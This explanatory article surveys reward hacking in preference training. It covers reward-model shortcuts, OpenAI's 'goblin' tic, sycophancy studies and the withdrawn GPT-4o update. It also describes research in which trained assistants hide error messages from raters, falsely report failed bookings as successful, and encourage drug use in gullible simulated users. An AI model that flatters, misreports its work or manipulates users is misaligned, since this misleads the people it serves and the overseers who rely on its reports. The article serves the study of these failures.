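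The judge in that run wrote out its reasoning before each verdict. On a fixed set of stories, judges that did this agreed with the gold judge more often than judges that gave only a verdict. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, policies trained with the verdict-only judges reached higher peak ratings. Raychev and colleagues caution that the two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the reasoning itself may not have caused the lower peak ratings.

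### Which shortcuts do reward models learn?

A shortcut is a feature that accompanies people's choices in the training data without being the reason for them. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* argues that optimisation favours such features because producing them is easier than reasoning better. For example, adding three paragraphs to a review of a business plan is easier than checking the rent.

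Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for shortcuts by comparing how well reward models predict a choice when it was in their training data and when it wasn't. They trained the same 1-billion-parameter reward model 25 times on different subsets of a dataset. Each comparison in the dataset appeared in 20 of the subsets and was missing from the other five. If the models predicted a choice well only when they had trained on it, they must have memorised it. If they predicted it well either way, they were applying a general rule.

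The reward models learned general rules, including that longer, more complex answers are better and that answers should comply with the request. They applied these rules to new comparisons, but had to memorise the cases where people had chosen a short answer or a refusal.

Some of what the reward models memorised reflected how researchers had built the datasets. One dataset, PRISM, contains answers from 21 language models, and the reward models learned which model's style people tended to like. They had to memorise the cases where someone preferred an answer from an unpopular model. In the other dataset, memorisation was concentrated among users with at most a secondary education. These users wrote English as well as the others and asked about similar topics, but nearly all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment, and learning about recruitment waves doesn't help a reward model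 that is used elsewhere.

Verhoeven and colleagues also found that the models used much of their memory on easy comparisons, where people strongly preferred one answer. The standard loss encourages this because it keeps shrinking as the gap between the two scores widens. These findings are associations between features and predictions. The researchers did not test causation by altering features inside the reward models.

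In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) varied single features of an answer while keeping its content fixed. They gave five reward models school maths problems, each with a wrong answer of about 180 words, a correct one of about 170, and a version of the correct one padded to about 480. An older model picked the correct answer more often when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove the bias towards length, picked it less often when it was padded and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a long correct one.

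All five models also gave lower scores to answers that expressed doubt. Their accuracy at picking correct answers fell by an average of 22.6% when those answers began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Scores also varied with how closely an answer resembled the writing of particular language models. This effect was weak on average, accounting for about 1% of the variation in how the reward models ranked answers, but it reached 4% to 16% for some language models.

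### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a shortcut that reached a product. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly familiar, so staff looked for verbal tics. They found its use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and of "gremlin" by 52%, mostly in metaphors. The increases did not seem alarming until GPT-5.4 brought a larger one.

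Most of the mentions of goblins came from a "Nerdy" personality that ChatGPT offered, with instructions to be playful and to undercut pretension. It produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions, nearly 80 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI then compared answers to the same training tasks with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, the reward for the Nerdy style gave higher scores to answers that contained those words, which nobody had intended.

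OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions as with them. Developers also used the model's answers as examples for later models to imitate, which put the words back into the training data. OpenAI found mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons in that data as well, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

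OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the faulty reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had already begun training by then and inherited the habit, so the company added an instruction against it to Codex, its coding agent.

The comparison of scores is good evidence for where the habit began, because it held the task fixed. OpenAI inferred from the two parallel rises that the habit had spread to other personalities. That evidence is weaker, but it is consistent with the goblins reappearing in GPT-5.5, which never had a Nerdy setting. An occasional mention of a goblin does little harm, but a reward that slightly favoured unwarranted confidence could spread overconfidence in the same way, and readers would find that much harder to notice.

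### How well do the usual repairs work?

The most common safeguard is the KL penalty. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, it worked like stopping training early. The true reward at any given KL divergence was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty could keep training from going past the point where the true reward peaked, but it could not raise that peak. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. A developer also needs an independent measure of quality to know when to stop, because the proxy reward doesn't show when the true reward has peaked.

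A model's behaviour can change a lot even when its KL divergence from the reference policy is small. Suppose the reference policy gives some answer once in a million times, and training raises that to once in a hundred. The KL divergence is then only about 0.08 nats. If the reward model overrates the answer by 1,000 points, the average score rises by about 10, and a typical KL penalty would be too small to prevent the change. KL penalties work best when the reward model's errors are moderate.

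Ensembles deal with the errors more directly. Developers train several reward models and treat disagreement between them as a warning. Suppose three models give a gushing reply scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, and a candid reply 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5. The gushing reply has the higher average, but the candid one ranks higher if developers judge each reply by its lowest score. Cautious scoring similarly lowers an answer's score in proportion to the uncertainty about it. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao that a policy trained on the best-fitting scores can fail where one trained on cautious scores succeeds, provided the data covers the relevant answers.

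These methods help when the reward models make different mistakes. If all of them learned from the same comparisons to favor long answers, they will all give a ten-page reply a high score, with no disagreement to signal the mistake. Ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking", according to the title of a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues, which Aouad and colleagues cite.

Collecting fresh comparisons as the policy changes addresses the cause of the fall, because the reward model then learns about the answers that the policy now gives. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula for reinforcement learning. If developers refit the reward model at regular intervals, dividing the distance d into k equal stages, the final true reward is higher by b × d × ln k. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, a single stage reaches a peak gain of 1.36, and covering the same distance in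 two stages would add another 0.94. The estimate, which Gao and colleagues did not test, assumes that a and b stay the same across stages and that the distances add up. It also implies that refitting does not reduce the losses from random noise. The main practical drawback is the cost of new human judgements, which tempts developers to use a fixed AI judge, as in Raychev and colleagues' experiment.

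Developers who know of a shortcut can try to remove it from the reward. The simplest way is to subtract points for the feature being exploited, such as length. Fein and colleagues instead edit the reward model's internal activations, the numbers it computes before the score. They average the activations for hedged and direct answers separately, take the difference between the averages as the direction that represents hedging, and remove the component along that direction before the model calculates the score.

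Applying this edit to length barely changed accuracy on a standard benchmark, which went from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the models chose among 64 answers to each maths problem, the share of correct choices rose from 62.1% to 62.8% after the edit. The edit also reduced the penalty for hedging, but a similar edit for sycophancy could not reduce agreement with users' wrong answers without also reducing agreement with their right ones.

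Rafailov and colleagues tried correcting for length in DPO and found that this did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

### When removing one bias creates another

Shortcuts tend to be correlated. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that removing one shortcut can therefore push training towards another. They call this reward bias substitution, and they tested it with the most common fix.

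They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by reinforcement learning against an 8-billion-parameter reward model, and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). They ran each version four times. Between no penalty and the largest one, the results changed as follows:

| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of answers (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
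| Average confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right from wrong answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The third measure is the chance that a correct answer came with higher stated confidence than an incorrect one, so 0.5 would mean that confidence didn't help tell them apart. The penalty shortened the answers, but it also made the model more confident while it was getting more questions wrong. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a developer who checked only length and that test would have concluded that the penalty worked.

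Without the length penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed where they had been before training, which shows that the penalty caused the rise in confidence and the drop in accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues argue that expressions of doubt add words and already score poorly with reward models, so a length penalty removes them first. This explanation fits the rise in confidence, but the drop in accuracy may have other causes too, since a shorter answer leaves less room to work towards the right fact. The experiment used one small policy and one reward model, so it shows that substitution can happen in ordinary training but not how often it does.

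The researchers also retested two published repairs on five reward models. One, by Huang and colleagues, adjusts scores so that they no longer rise with answer length. Across a whole set of prompts, it reduced the average correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-n sampling compares answers to the same prompt, and in those comparisons the four newest reward models favoured shorter answers after the repair. Three of them had a stronger length bias than before. In one case, accuracy on maths problems fell by 3.6 points. The other repair, Fein and colleagues' edit, improved results for four of the five reward models.

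Lamparth and colleagues then examined 30 published repairs. Many of these may work, but none of the publications reported enough evidence to show that the repair had removed a bias without creating another. For five repairs, quality fell in at least one setting, though for two of them the drop appeared only in the retests. For another 12, the developers reported better answers from the trained policy but did not check a stated list of other shortcuts. For the remaining 13, they did not measure the quality of the trained policy's answers.

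### Why a fixed test set cannot reveal the problem

Developers usually test a repaired reward model on a fixed set of answers. They might measure how often it picks the answer people preferred, or how closely its scores follow answer length. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such measure can show whether a repair worked, even if the test set lists the true reward of every answer.

The proof describes four developers who use the same reward model, the same repair and the same test set, so every score they could calculate from the test set is identical. They differ only in the reference policy from which they start training. After training, the first has a better policy with no side effects, the second has a better policy that relies more on a different shortcut, the third has exchanged one bias for another without any improvement, and the fourth has a worse policy. A developer therefore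 cannot predict from the test scores which of these outcomes to expect.

The reference policy matters because training only reweights the answers that this policy already gives. Suppose length and confidence each follow a bell curve among its answers, and the reward model adds one point for each standard deviation of either. At β = 1, training raises average confidence by 1 + c standard deviations, where c is the correlation between length and confidence in those answers. Once a repair removes the points for length, the increase is 1. If c is 0, the repair doesn't change the increase in confidence. If confident answers tend to be shorter, so that c is −0.5, the reward for length had limited the increase, and the repair doubles it from 0.5 to 1. The test set contains other answers, so its scores don't measure c.

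The theorem shows that a good result on a fixed test set is never sufficient evidence, though it may still go along with success in many real cases. A companion proof shows what would be sufficient. Developers have to train one policy on the original reward and another on the repaired one, and compare the answers that the two policies give. They need to know whether true quality changed and whether any other shortcut became more or less common:

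| True quality | Other shortcuts unchanged | Another shortcut changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | The repair worked | The repair helped but had a side effect |
| Stays the same | The repair had no effect | Bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Bias substitution |

This doesn't require a full training run. Lamparth and colleagues recommend best-of-n sampling or a short run of reinforcement learning, with at least two reference policies from different model families. They ask developers to track at least length, confidence and sycophancy. Developers should also report whether the repair changed the overall size of the scores. Doubling every score has the same effect on training as halving β, so a repair can make optimisation stronger or weaker without changing how the reward model ranks any pair of answers.

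True quality is still difficult to measure, because most advice has no equivalent of accuracy on trivia questions. The comparison can also detect only the shortcuts that someone has thought to measure. OpenAI's first check for verbal tics covered "goblin" and "gremlin" because a safety researcher had come across a few examples and asked colleagues to add the words.

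## What if the people giving feedback are mistaken, flattered or misled?

Unlike the gold model in Gao and colleagues' experiments, real raters make mistakes, and a reward model that predicted their choices perfectly would reproduce all their mistakes. Training would raise the score as the developers intended, but the assistant would still give the next baker bad advice.

More data helps when raters usually pick the better reply, but it makes the wrong result more likely when they usually pick the worse one. Suppose each rater has a 60% chance of picking the better of two replies, independently of the others. A majority of 101 raters then picks the better reply about 98% of the time. Now suppose the worse reply is more flattering, so each rater has only a 40% chance of picking the better one. A majority of 11 raters is then right about 25% of the time, and a majority of 101 only about 2%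 of the time. Fitting scores to the comparisons has a similar problem. As comparisons accumulate, the better reply's estimated score minus the worse reply's approaches ln(40/60), or about −0.4. This matches what raters choose but ranks the worse reply higher. A KL penalty limits how far training shifts the policy toward the worse reply, but it can't make training favor the better one.

### Do people prefer replies that agree with them?

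Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) provided early evidence in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that human feedback encourages it. They tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, which commented more favourably on a poem or an argument when users said they liked it or had written it. When users answered "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. A user who tentatively suggested a wrong answer could reduce an assistant's accuracy by up to 27%.

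To see whether raters reward such behaviour, the researchers took 15,000 comparisons from a dataset that Anthropic used for training. They used GPT-4 to label the answers for 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and a statistical model to predict raters' choices from those labels. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6%. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

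A further test used 266 misconceptions, each stated by a user. The researchers compared replies that corrected the user with a persuasive reply that agreed. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the agreeing reply higher than a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained why the user was wrong above the agreeing reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply scored higher 45% of the time. Human crowd-workers also tended to prefer the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

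The crowd-workers were not the users who held the misconceptions, so flattery does not explain their errors. They had no internet access and found some of the false replies persuasive. If they had reliably chosen the truthful replies, Anthropic could have improved its reward model by collecting more of the same feedback.

### How common is sycophancy in newer systems?

Fein and colleagues tested sycophancy in five reward models using questions with known answers. They kept only the questions that a reward model got right when the user expressed no opinion, then added the user's suggested answer. Ideally, a reward model would favour the user's answer if and only if it was right.

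| Reward model | Sides with a wrong user | Sides with a right user |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 63% | 60% |
| Skywork-Qwen, 0.6 billion parameters | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Qwen, 8 billion | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork-Llama, 8 billion | 31% | 89% |
| AllenAI-Llama, 8 billion | 58% | over 99% |

The oldest model agreed with users about equally often whether they were right or wrong. The newer models did better, but even the best switched away from an answer it had ranked first about a quarter of the time.

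Advice about personal conflicts can't be checked against correct answers, so *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots' replies with people's. On general requests for advice, human replies endorsed what the user had done or planned 39% of the time, and the average for 11 AI models was 48 percentage points higher. (The study reports this as "48% more", but the numbers are differences in percentage points. The Decoder gives the range across models as 38 to 55 points.) On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had blamed the poster, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. They also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful actions that included forging a supervisor's signature.

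The figures for general advice and harmful actions count only replies that explicitly took a side. The median model took a side in 885 of 3,027 replies to requests for general advice, so outright approval made up a smaller share of all replies than the percentages shown. The tests ran between March and August 2025, according to Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint, and newer models may behave differently.

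The researchers also ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to treat their conduct as either justified or unjustified. People who talked to the approving version felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. Across the experiments, participants rated approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In two experiments, they also rated their likelihood of returning for similar advice 13% higher.

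The live chats alone don't show that people reward bad advice, because the critical version condemned participants whatever they had done, and some may have rated it lower for being unfair. The other two experiments are stronger evidence. Participants played the person the Reddit community had blamed for a conflict, and they still gave higher ratings to replies that took that person's side. None of the experiments included a neutral reply, so they can't separate liking approval from disliking criticism. In either case, training on these ratings would teach the system to approve.

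### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The relative weights of these signals affect how the model behaves. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

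Changes that are harmless separately can together make the combined score favor flattery. In an example with invented numbers, the primary signal gives a candid reply 0.8 and a gushing one 0.5, while user ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9. If one change raises the share of user ratings from zero to 20% of the total, the candid reply still wins by 0.72 to 0.58. If a second change of the same size raises it to 40%, the gushing reply wins by 0.66 to 0.64.

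OpenAI's standard tests of the update gave good results, and the small number of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Their approval was weak reassurance, because the A/B tests relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up feedback that had just been added to the training. None of the checks before launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because users had responded well.

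The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, and committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests looked good.

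This is a reliable account of what OpenAI's tests missed, since the company was admitting its own mistake. It is less conclusive about the cause, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish measurements that separated the effect of the thumbs-up signal from the effects of the other changes.

### Does preference training cause sycophancy?

Much of a finished model's sycophancy may come from stages of training before preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three sycophancy tests on three families of open models after each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning on example answers, sycophancy scores were already at least 92% as high as they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In one family, OLMo 3,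 the largest rise in agreement with users' opinions came after preference training, during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) examined 13 versions of models from five families. They found that base models, trained only to predict text, rarely dropped a stated answer when the user objected, but every version with further training did so. Yang and colleagues found that base models often gave up correct answers, although these models also produced many malformed replies that the researchers had to filter out. Both studies found the behaviour in models with further training.

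Human preferences could still be a cause of sycophancy despite these results. In all three model families that Yang and colleagues studied, the preferred answers in the preference data activated an internal direction associated with sycophancy more strongly than the rejected ones. Larger models that had already undergone preference training also wrote much of the supervised fine-tuning material, so human preferences may have shaped the examples that the smaller models imitated. The models in the study had only 3 to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may differ.

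Preference training can remove sycophancy even if it starts elsewhere. Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning began, and pointed out that a reward model that strongly discouraged it should have trained it out. If raters like being agreed with, their feedback leaves the sycophancy in place.

### When raters see only part of what happened

AI assistants do much of their work out of the user's sight, such as running commands or reading web pages. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses raters who judge sensibly from what they can see. In its first example, an assistant tries to install software, and the rater sees only a log. The assistant can keep error messages out of that log.

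As an invented example, suppose a successful installation is worth 6 points, a visible failure −5 and doing nothing 0. A hidden failure is worth −6, because the user doesn't know there is anything to fix. If half of all attempts succeed, an attempt is worth 0.5 points on average with errors visible and 0 with errors hidden.

The rater has to guess why a log is empty. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant hid a failure and a 90% chance that it did nothing, she values an empty log at −0.6. Trying while hiding errors then appears worth 2.7 points on average, since half the attempts score 6 and the other half −0.6. Trying openly appears worth its true value of 0.5. Training therefore teaches the assistant to hide errors. It would stop doing so only if the rater put the chance of a hidden failure above 83%.

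Too much suspicion causes a different problem. In the second example, a successful installation normally leaves the log empty, but the assistant can print a long report that the user would rather not read. Suppose success is worth 6 points without the report and 5 with it, and doing nothing is worth 0. A rater who sees an empty log and thinks success and doing nothing are equally likely gives it 3. She gives the long report 5, so training teaches the assistant to print the report even though the user would prefer a successful installation without it.

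Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these patterns must appear whenever the policy that looks best to the rater is worse than the truly best policy, and the truly best policy does not look best to her. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observations. It starts from an identity:

apparent value − true value = average overestimate − average underestimate.

The policy that training selects looks better to the rater than the truly best policy but is worth less. The rater must therefore either overestimate the selected policy more than the best one or underestimate it less. Lang and colleagues call the first pattern *deceptive inflation* and the second *overjustification*. Neither definition requires the system to intend anything.

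The result holds even with unlimited comparisons, because more comparisons only make the reward model better at predicting how things look to the rater. It also applies to DPO.

Developers could do better if they knew what each rater saw and what she believed about the parts she didn't see. They could look for the values that best explain her choices given those beliefs. In four simulated tests, standard RLHF never found the best policy, while this method found it in three, though Lang and colleagues attributed one success to luck. The method failed in one version of the first example, where a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. Developers therefore can't infer from the rater's choices how much she would mind the suppression. In the simulations, the method was also given the rater's beliefs, but in practice developers would have to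 work them out.

### Feedback that rewards persuasion

Two experiments from 2024 tried to show this failure in trained language models. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave raters three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a computer program. RLHF raised the share of outputs that raters approved by 6 to 14 percentage points, but barely raised the share that were correct. Among items that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share that raters accepted rose by 24 points for one set of answers and by 18 for programs. The trained models invented or cherry-picked evidence and wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests raters ran.

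These numbers are no longer good evidence about ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs that made the training set-up unrealistic and easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. They do not dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

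In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the model tried to book a ticket with a tool that failed, and the user couldn't see the failure. Admitting the error tended to earn a bad rating, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. In simulated therapy conversations, it learned to encourage drug use and violence when users wanted encouragement.

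The model could also learn to treat users differently. When only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, it encouraged those users and gave the others appropriate advice. The model had a clear cue, because the vulnerable users' background information hinted that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. A developer who checked a sample of conversations could easily miss this behaviour, and the manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

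Language models played the users in this experiment, and the researchers designed the ratings to be exploitable. The experiment therefore shows what training on such feedback can do, but not how often real users give it. A milder version of the problem later reached a real product in the GPT-4o update.

### Does it help to give raters more information, time or assistance?

The main reply to these problems is that developers can help raters judge better by showing them what the system did, giving them time to check it and providing an AI model that points out errors. Based on their results, Sharma and colleagues called for methods that go beyond unaided, non-expert ratings.

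They also tested how far better judgement could reduce sycophancy. They had a model write 4,096 deliberately sycophantic drafts for each misconception, a few of which told the truth anyway, and used different judges to pick the best draft. On the hardest misconceptions, a judge that always preferred the truth still picked a sycophantic reply about 25% of the time, because some sets of drafts contained no good alternative. With Claude 2's reward model as the judge, the figure was about 75%. Sycophancy also fell when the conversation that the reward model scored included an explicit request for truthful answers, a change that took almost no extra work. The perfect judge was hypothetical, so the test measures the possible gain, not what real raters with better tools would achieve.

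The evidence on how time affects raters' judgments is indirect. The correct answers in Wen and colleagues' reading task came from groups of three to five people with no time limit. Raters with three minutes disagreed with those answers more than 40% of the time, even before the model was trained with RLHF. Extra time changes people's verdicts on hard questions, although the comparison can't show how often the groups were wrong. More time also costs more, which is one reason developers use quick ratings.

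Giving people more information helps only if it bears on the quality of the advice. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, some participants believed a reply came from an AI system and others believed it came from a person. Participants trusted the AI less, but its approval influenced them just as much. In Lang and colleagues' examples, showing raters the full log would remove the problem because nothing would be hidden, but a real log may run to thousands of lines that nobody has time to read.

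An AI assistant could read those lines, provided it doesn't share the rater's weaknesses. Williams and colleagues used AI judges to filter problematic conversations out of the training data. This worked better than mixing in safety examples, but in some settings the model learned subtler forms of manipulation that the judges missed. For factual questions, developers could also hide the user's opinion from the AI judge, because Fein and colleagues' reward models sided with wrong users on questions the models got right when no user had suggested an answer. That wouldn't work for personal advice, where the judge often has only the user's account to go on.

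Developers also have to act on better judgement when they get it. OpenAI's expert testers spent far longer with the new GPT-4o than someone pressing a thumbs-up button, and some noticed that something was wrong. They could not say exactly what, and the company gave more weight to the ratings. Even an expert with unlimited time can't know whether the baker's shop will be paying its rent in two years, so some researchers collect feedback after the outcome instead.

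## Does it help to ask people after the outcome?

When the baker rates a reply about her business plan, her rating depends on a guess about whether the shop will attract customers and cover its rent, and she bases that guess partly on the reply itself. An assistant can therefore earn a better rating by making her more optimistic, even if the shop is no more likely to succeed. After OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o, it promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. One way to do that is to ask for the rating later, when the outcome is known.

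Real outcomes take time, and letting people follow bad advice so that developers can learn from it could harm them. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes simulating the outcome instead. Its method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, adds one step to RLHF or DPO. After the assistant replies, a language model simulates what the user decides to do and what happens next, and the rater sees the result before giving feedback.

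### Why a simulated outcome is harder to inflate

Liang and colleagues measure advice by the user's utility, the total benefit she gets from what happens after the conversation. The *foresight value* of a conversation is the utility the user expects, given what she believes when the conversation ends. The *hindsight value* is the expected utility according to a world model, a system that predicts the consequences of actions.

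Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. Buying nothing is worth 0 to her, buying an unsuitable television is worth −1, and buying a suitable one would be worth 1. If a chatbot tells her the truth, she buys nothing and gets 0. If it falsely tells her that a certain television has 8K, and she is 95% sure that this is true, she expects the purchase to be worth 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.9. This is the foresight value, so an immediate rating favours the lie. The hindsight value, calculated with an accurate world model, is −1, which favours honesty.

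Honesty can still score higher than lying when the world model is quite inaccurate. If 30% of the model's simulations wrongly give the television 8K, the lie is worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, still less than 0. It would be worth more than 0 only if more than half of the simulations were wrong. A more convincing lie might raise the shopper's confidence from 95% to 99%, but it would still be worth −0.4.

This argument holds only if the simulated outcome is independent of what the system told the user. The conversation may affect which television she buys, but must not change how that television turns out. Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of the world model's prompt. Otherwise the world model might treat the chatbot's claim as evidence and simulate an 8K picture. The chatbot could then inflate the outcome just as it inflated the forecast.

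Even when the condition holds, the assistant still chooses what to recommend. If the world model overrates shops with long opening hours, for example, training will favour advice to stay open late. That would be ordinary overoptimisation of a proxy that includes the world model. The rater also sees the conversation, not just the outcome, so a reply may still be rated somewhat higher for its charm.

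### Experiments with simulated users

Liang and colleagues trained chatbots to advise on products, restaurants and online courses. In each setting, the chatbot had a table of three options, each with a price and eight features. The user had one essential requirement and could not see the features, so she had to ask the chatbot about them. In some versions, she could not see the prices either.

The researchers measured true utility by what the user bought. In a shop, buying nothing scores 0 and buying a product that misses the requirement scores −1. A suitable product scores the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,000 when $800 would have done scores 0.8. An unsuitable purchase scores much worse than overpaying, since even paying $8,000 would score 0.1. A shopper should buy the $1,000 product only if she is more than about 56% sure that it is suitable.

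A 70-billion-parameter Llama model simulated the user and the outcome, then judged which of two conversations was better. The researchers used its 11,000 comparisons for each setting to train and validate chatbots with 7 and 8 billion parameters. With "partial hindsight", the simulated user learned whether the product she had bought met her requirement, while "oracle hindsight" gave her full information about the outcome.

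The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model in the shop, after reinforcement learning. Satisfaction runs from −1 to 1.

| Feedback used in training | Average satisfaction | Average true utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Partial hindsight, 70-billion-parameter world model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Partial hindsight, chatbot's own model as world model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated users bought something that failed their requirement. Yet the users were almost perfectly satisfied. With partial hindsight, they were less satisfied but made better purchases, and most of the gain remained when a much weaker model simulated the outcomes. With immediate feedback, DPO did less damage than reinforcement learning, averaging −0.51, and with hindsight both methods reached 0.18. In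 the restaurant and course settings, immediate feedback again raised satisfaction and lowered true utility, while hindsight feedback raised true utility.

All the training conversations were about products, but the effects extended beyond shopping. On a set of tests for made-up facts, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 0.44 before this training, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback and 0.50 after training on hindsight feedback.

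### What happened with real people

The researchers then tested two versions of the 8-billion-parameter chatbot on 200 people, who each shopped for one product. Participants received a requirement, asked about features or prices, and decided whether to buy. They rated the chatbot, and buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers calculated the regret rate from those choices.

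| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The immediate ratings were nearly equal, so a company that only asked users at the end of a conversation would have had no reason to prefer either chatbot. The difference appeared only when people learned what they had bought. Immediate ratings rose with true utility for the chatbot trained on hindsight, but had no significant correlation with it for the other chatbot.

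This is good evidence that immediate ratings can miss serious harm, because real people made the decisions and the true-utility score didn't depend on anyone's opinion. It is weaker evidence about ordinary chatbot use, because the researchers generated the chatbots' replies in advance, tested only ten shopping scenarios, and didn't have participants live with the products they chose.

The use of small chatbots also limits the results. Newer and larger assistants may be much less likely to misread or falsify a product table, which would leave less for hindsight to correct. The incentive to inflate a forecast doesn't depend on model size, but these experiments can't show how strongly it would affect a current assistant.

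The simulated judge is harder to assess. Liang and colleagues compared its preferences with the majority view of 30 people in each of ten scenarios, and it matched all ten. A judge that agreed with the majority only 75% of the time would still have about a 6% chance of doing this. The judge is therefore unlikely to be poor, but the check doesn't show that it is excellent. The check also covered only shopping, where a product either has a feature or lacks it, and didn't test advice that sensible people disagree about.

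Another weakness of partial hindsight is that it doesn't show people what would have happened if they had chosen differently. In one failure case the researchers report, a customer wants the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. One costs $950 and another $770. The chatbot trained on hindsight names only the $950 one, so the customer buys it and scores 0.81. She learns that it has adjustable racks and is satisfied, because nothing shows her the cheaper one. Similarly, a baker who follows advice to open a shop finds out how the shop did, but not how she would have done if she had waited.

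### Can people judge the past accurately?

Participants in the shopping study rated an outcome moments after learning it. The baker would have to look back over two years, and psychologists have found several systematic errors in such judgements.

In an experiment that Daniel Kahneman and colleagues published in 1993, people held a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed slightly. When they were asked which trial they would repeat, most chose the longer one, although it included all the pain of the shorter one and some extra. This is an example of the *peak–end effect*, in which people judge an experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end, and largely ignore how long it lasted.

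Suppose the baker works with an assistant for ten weeks. One assistant would give her help worth 6 out of 10 every week. Another would give her help worth 3 for nine weeks and 9 in the last. The weekly averages are 6 and 3.6, so the first assistant is clearly better. But if she remembers only the average of the best week and the last week, she will rate the first assistant 6 and the second 9. Training on her later ratings would then favour a good finish over steady help.

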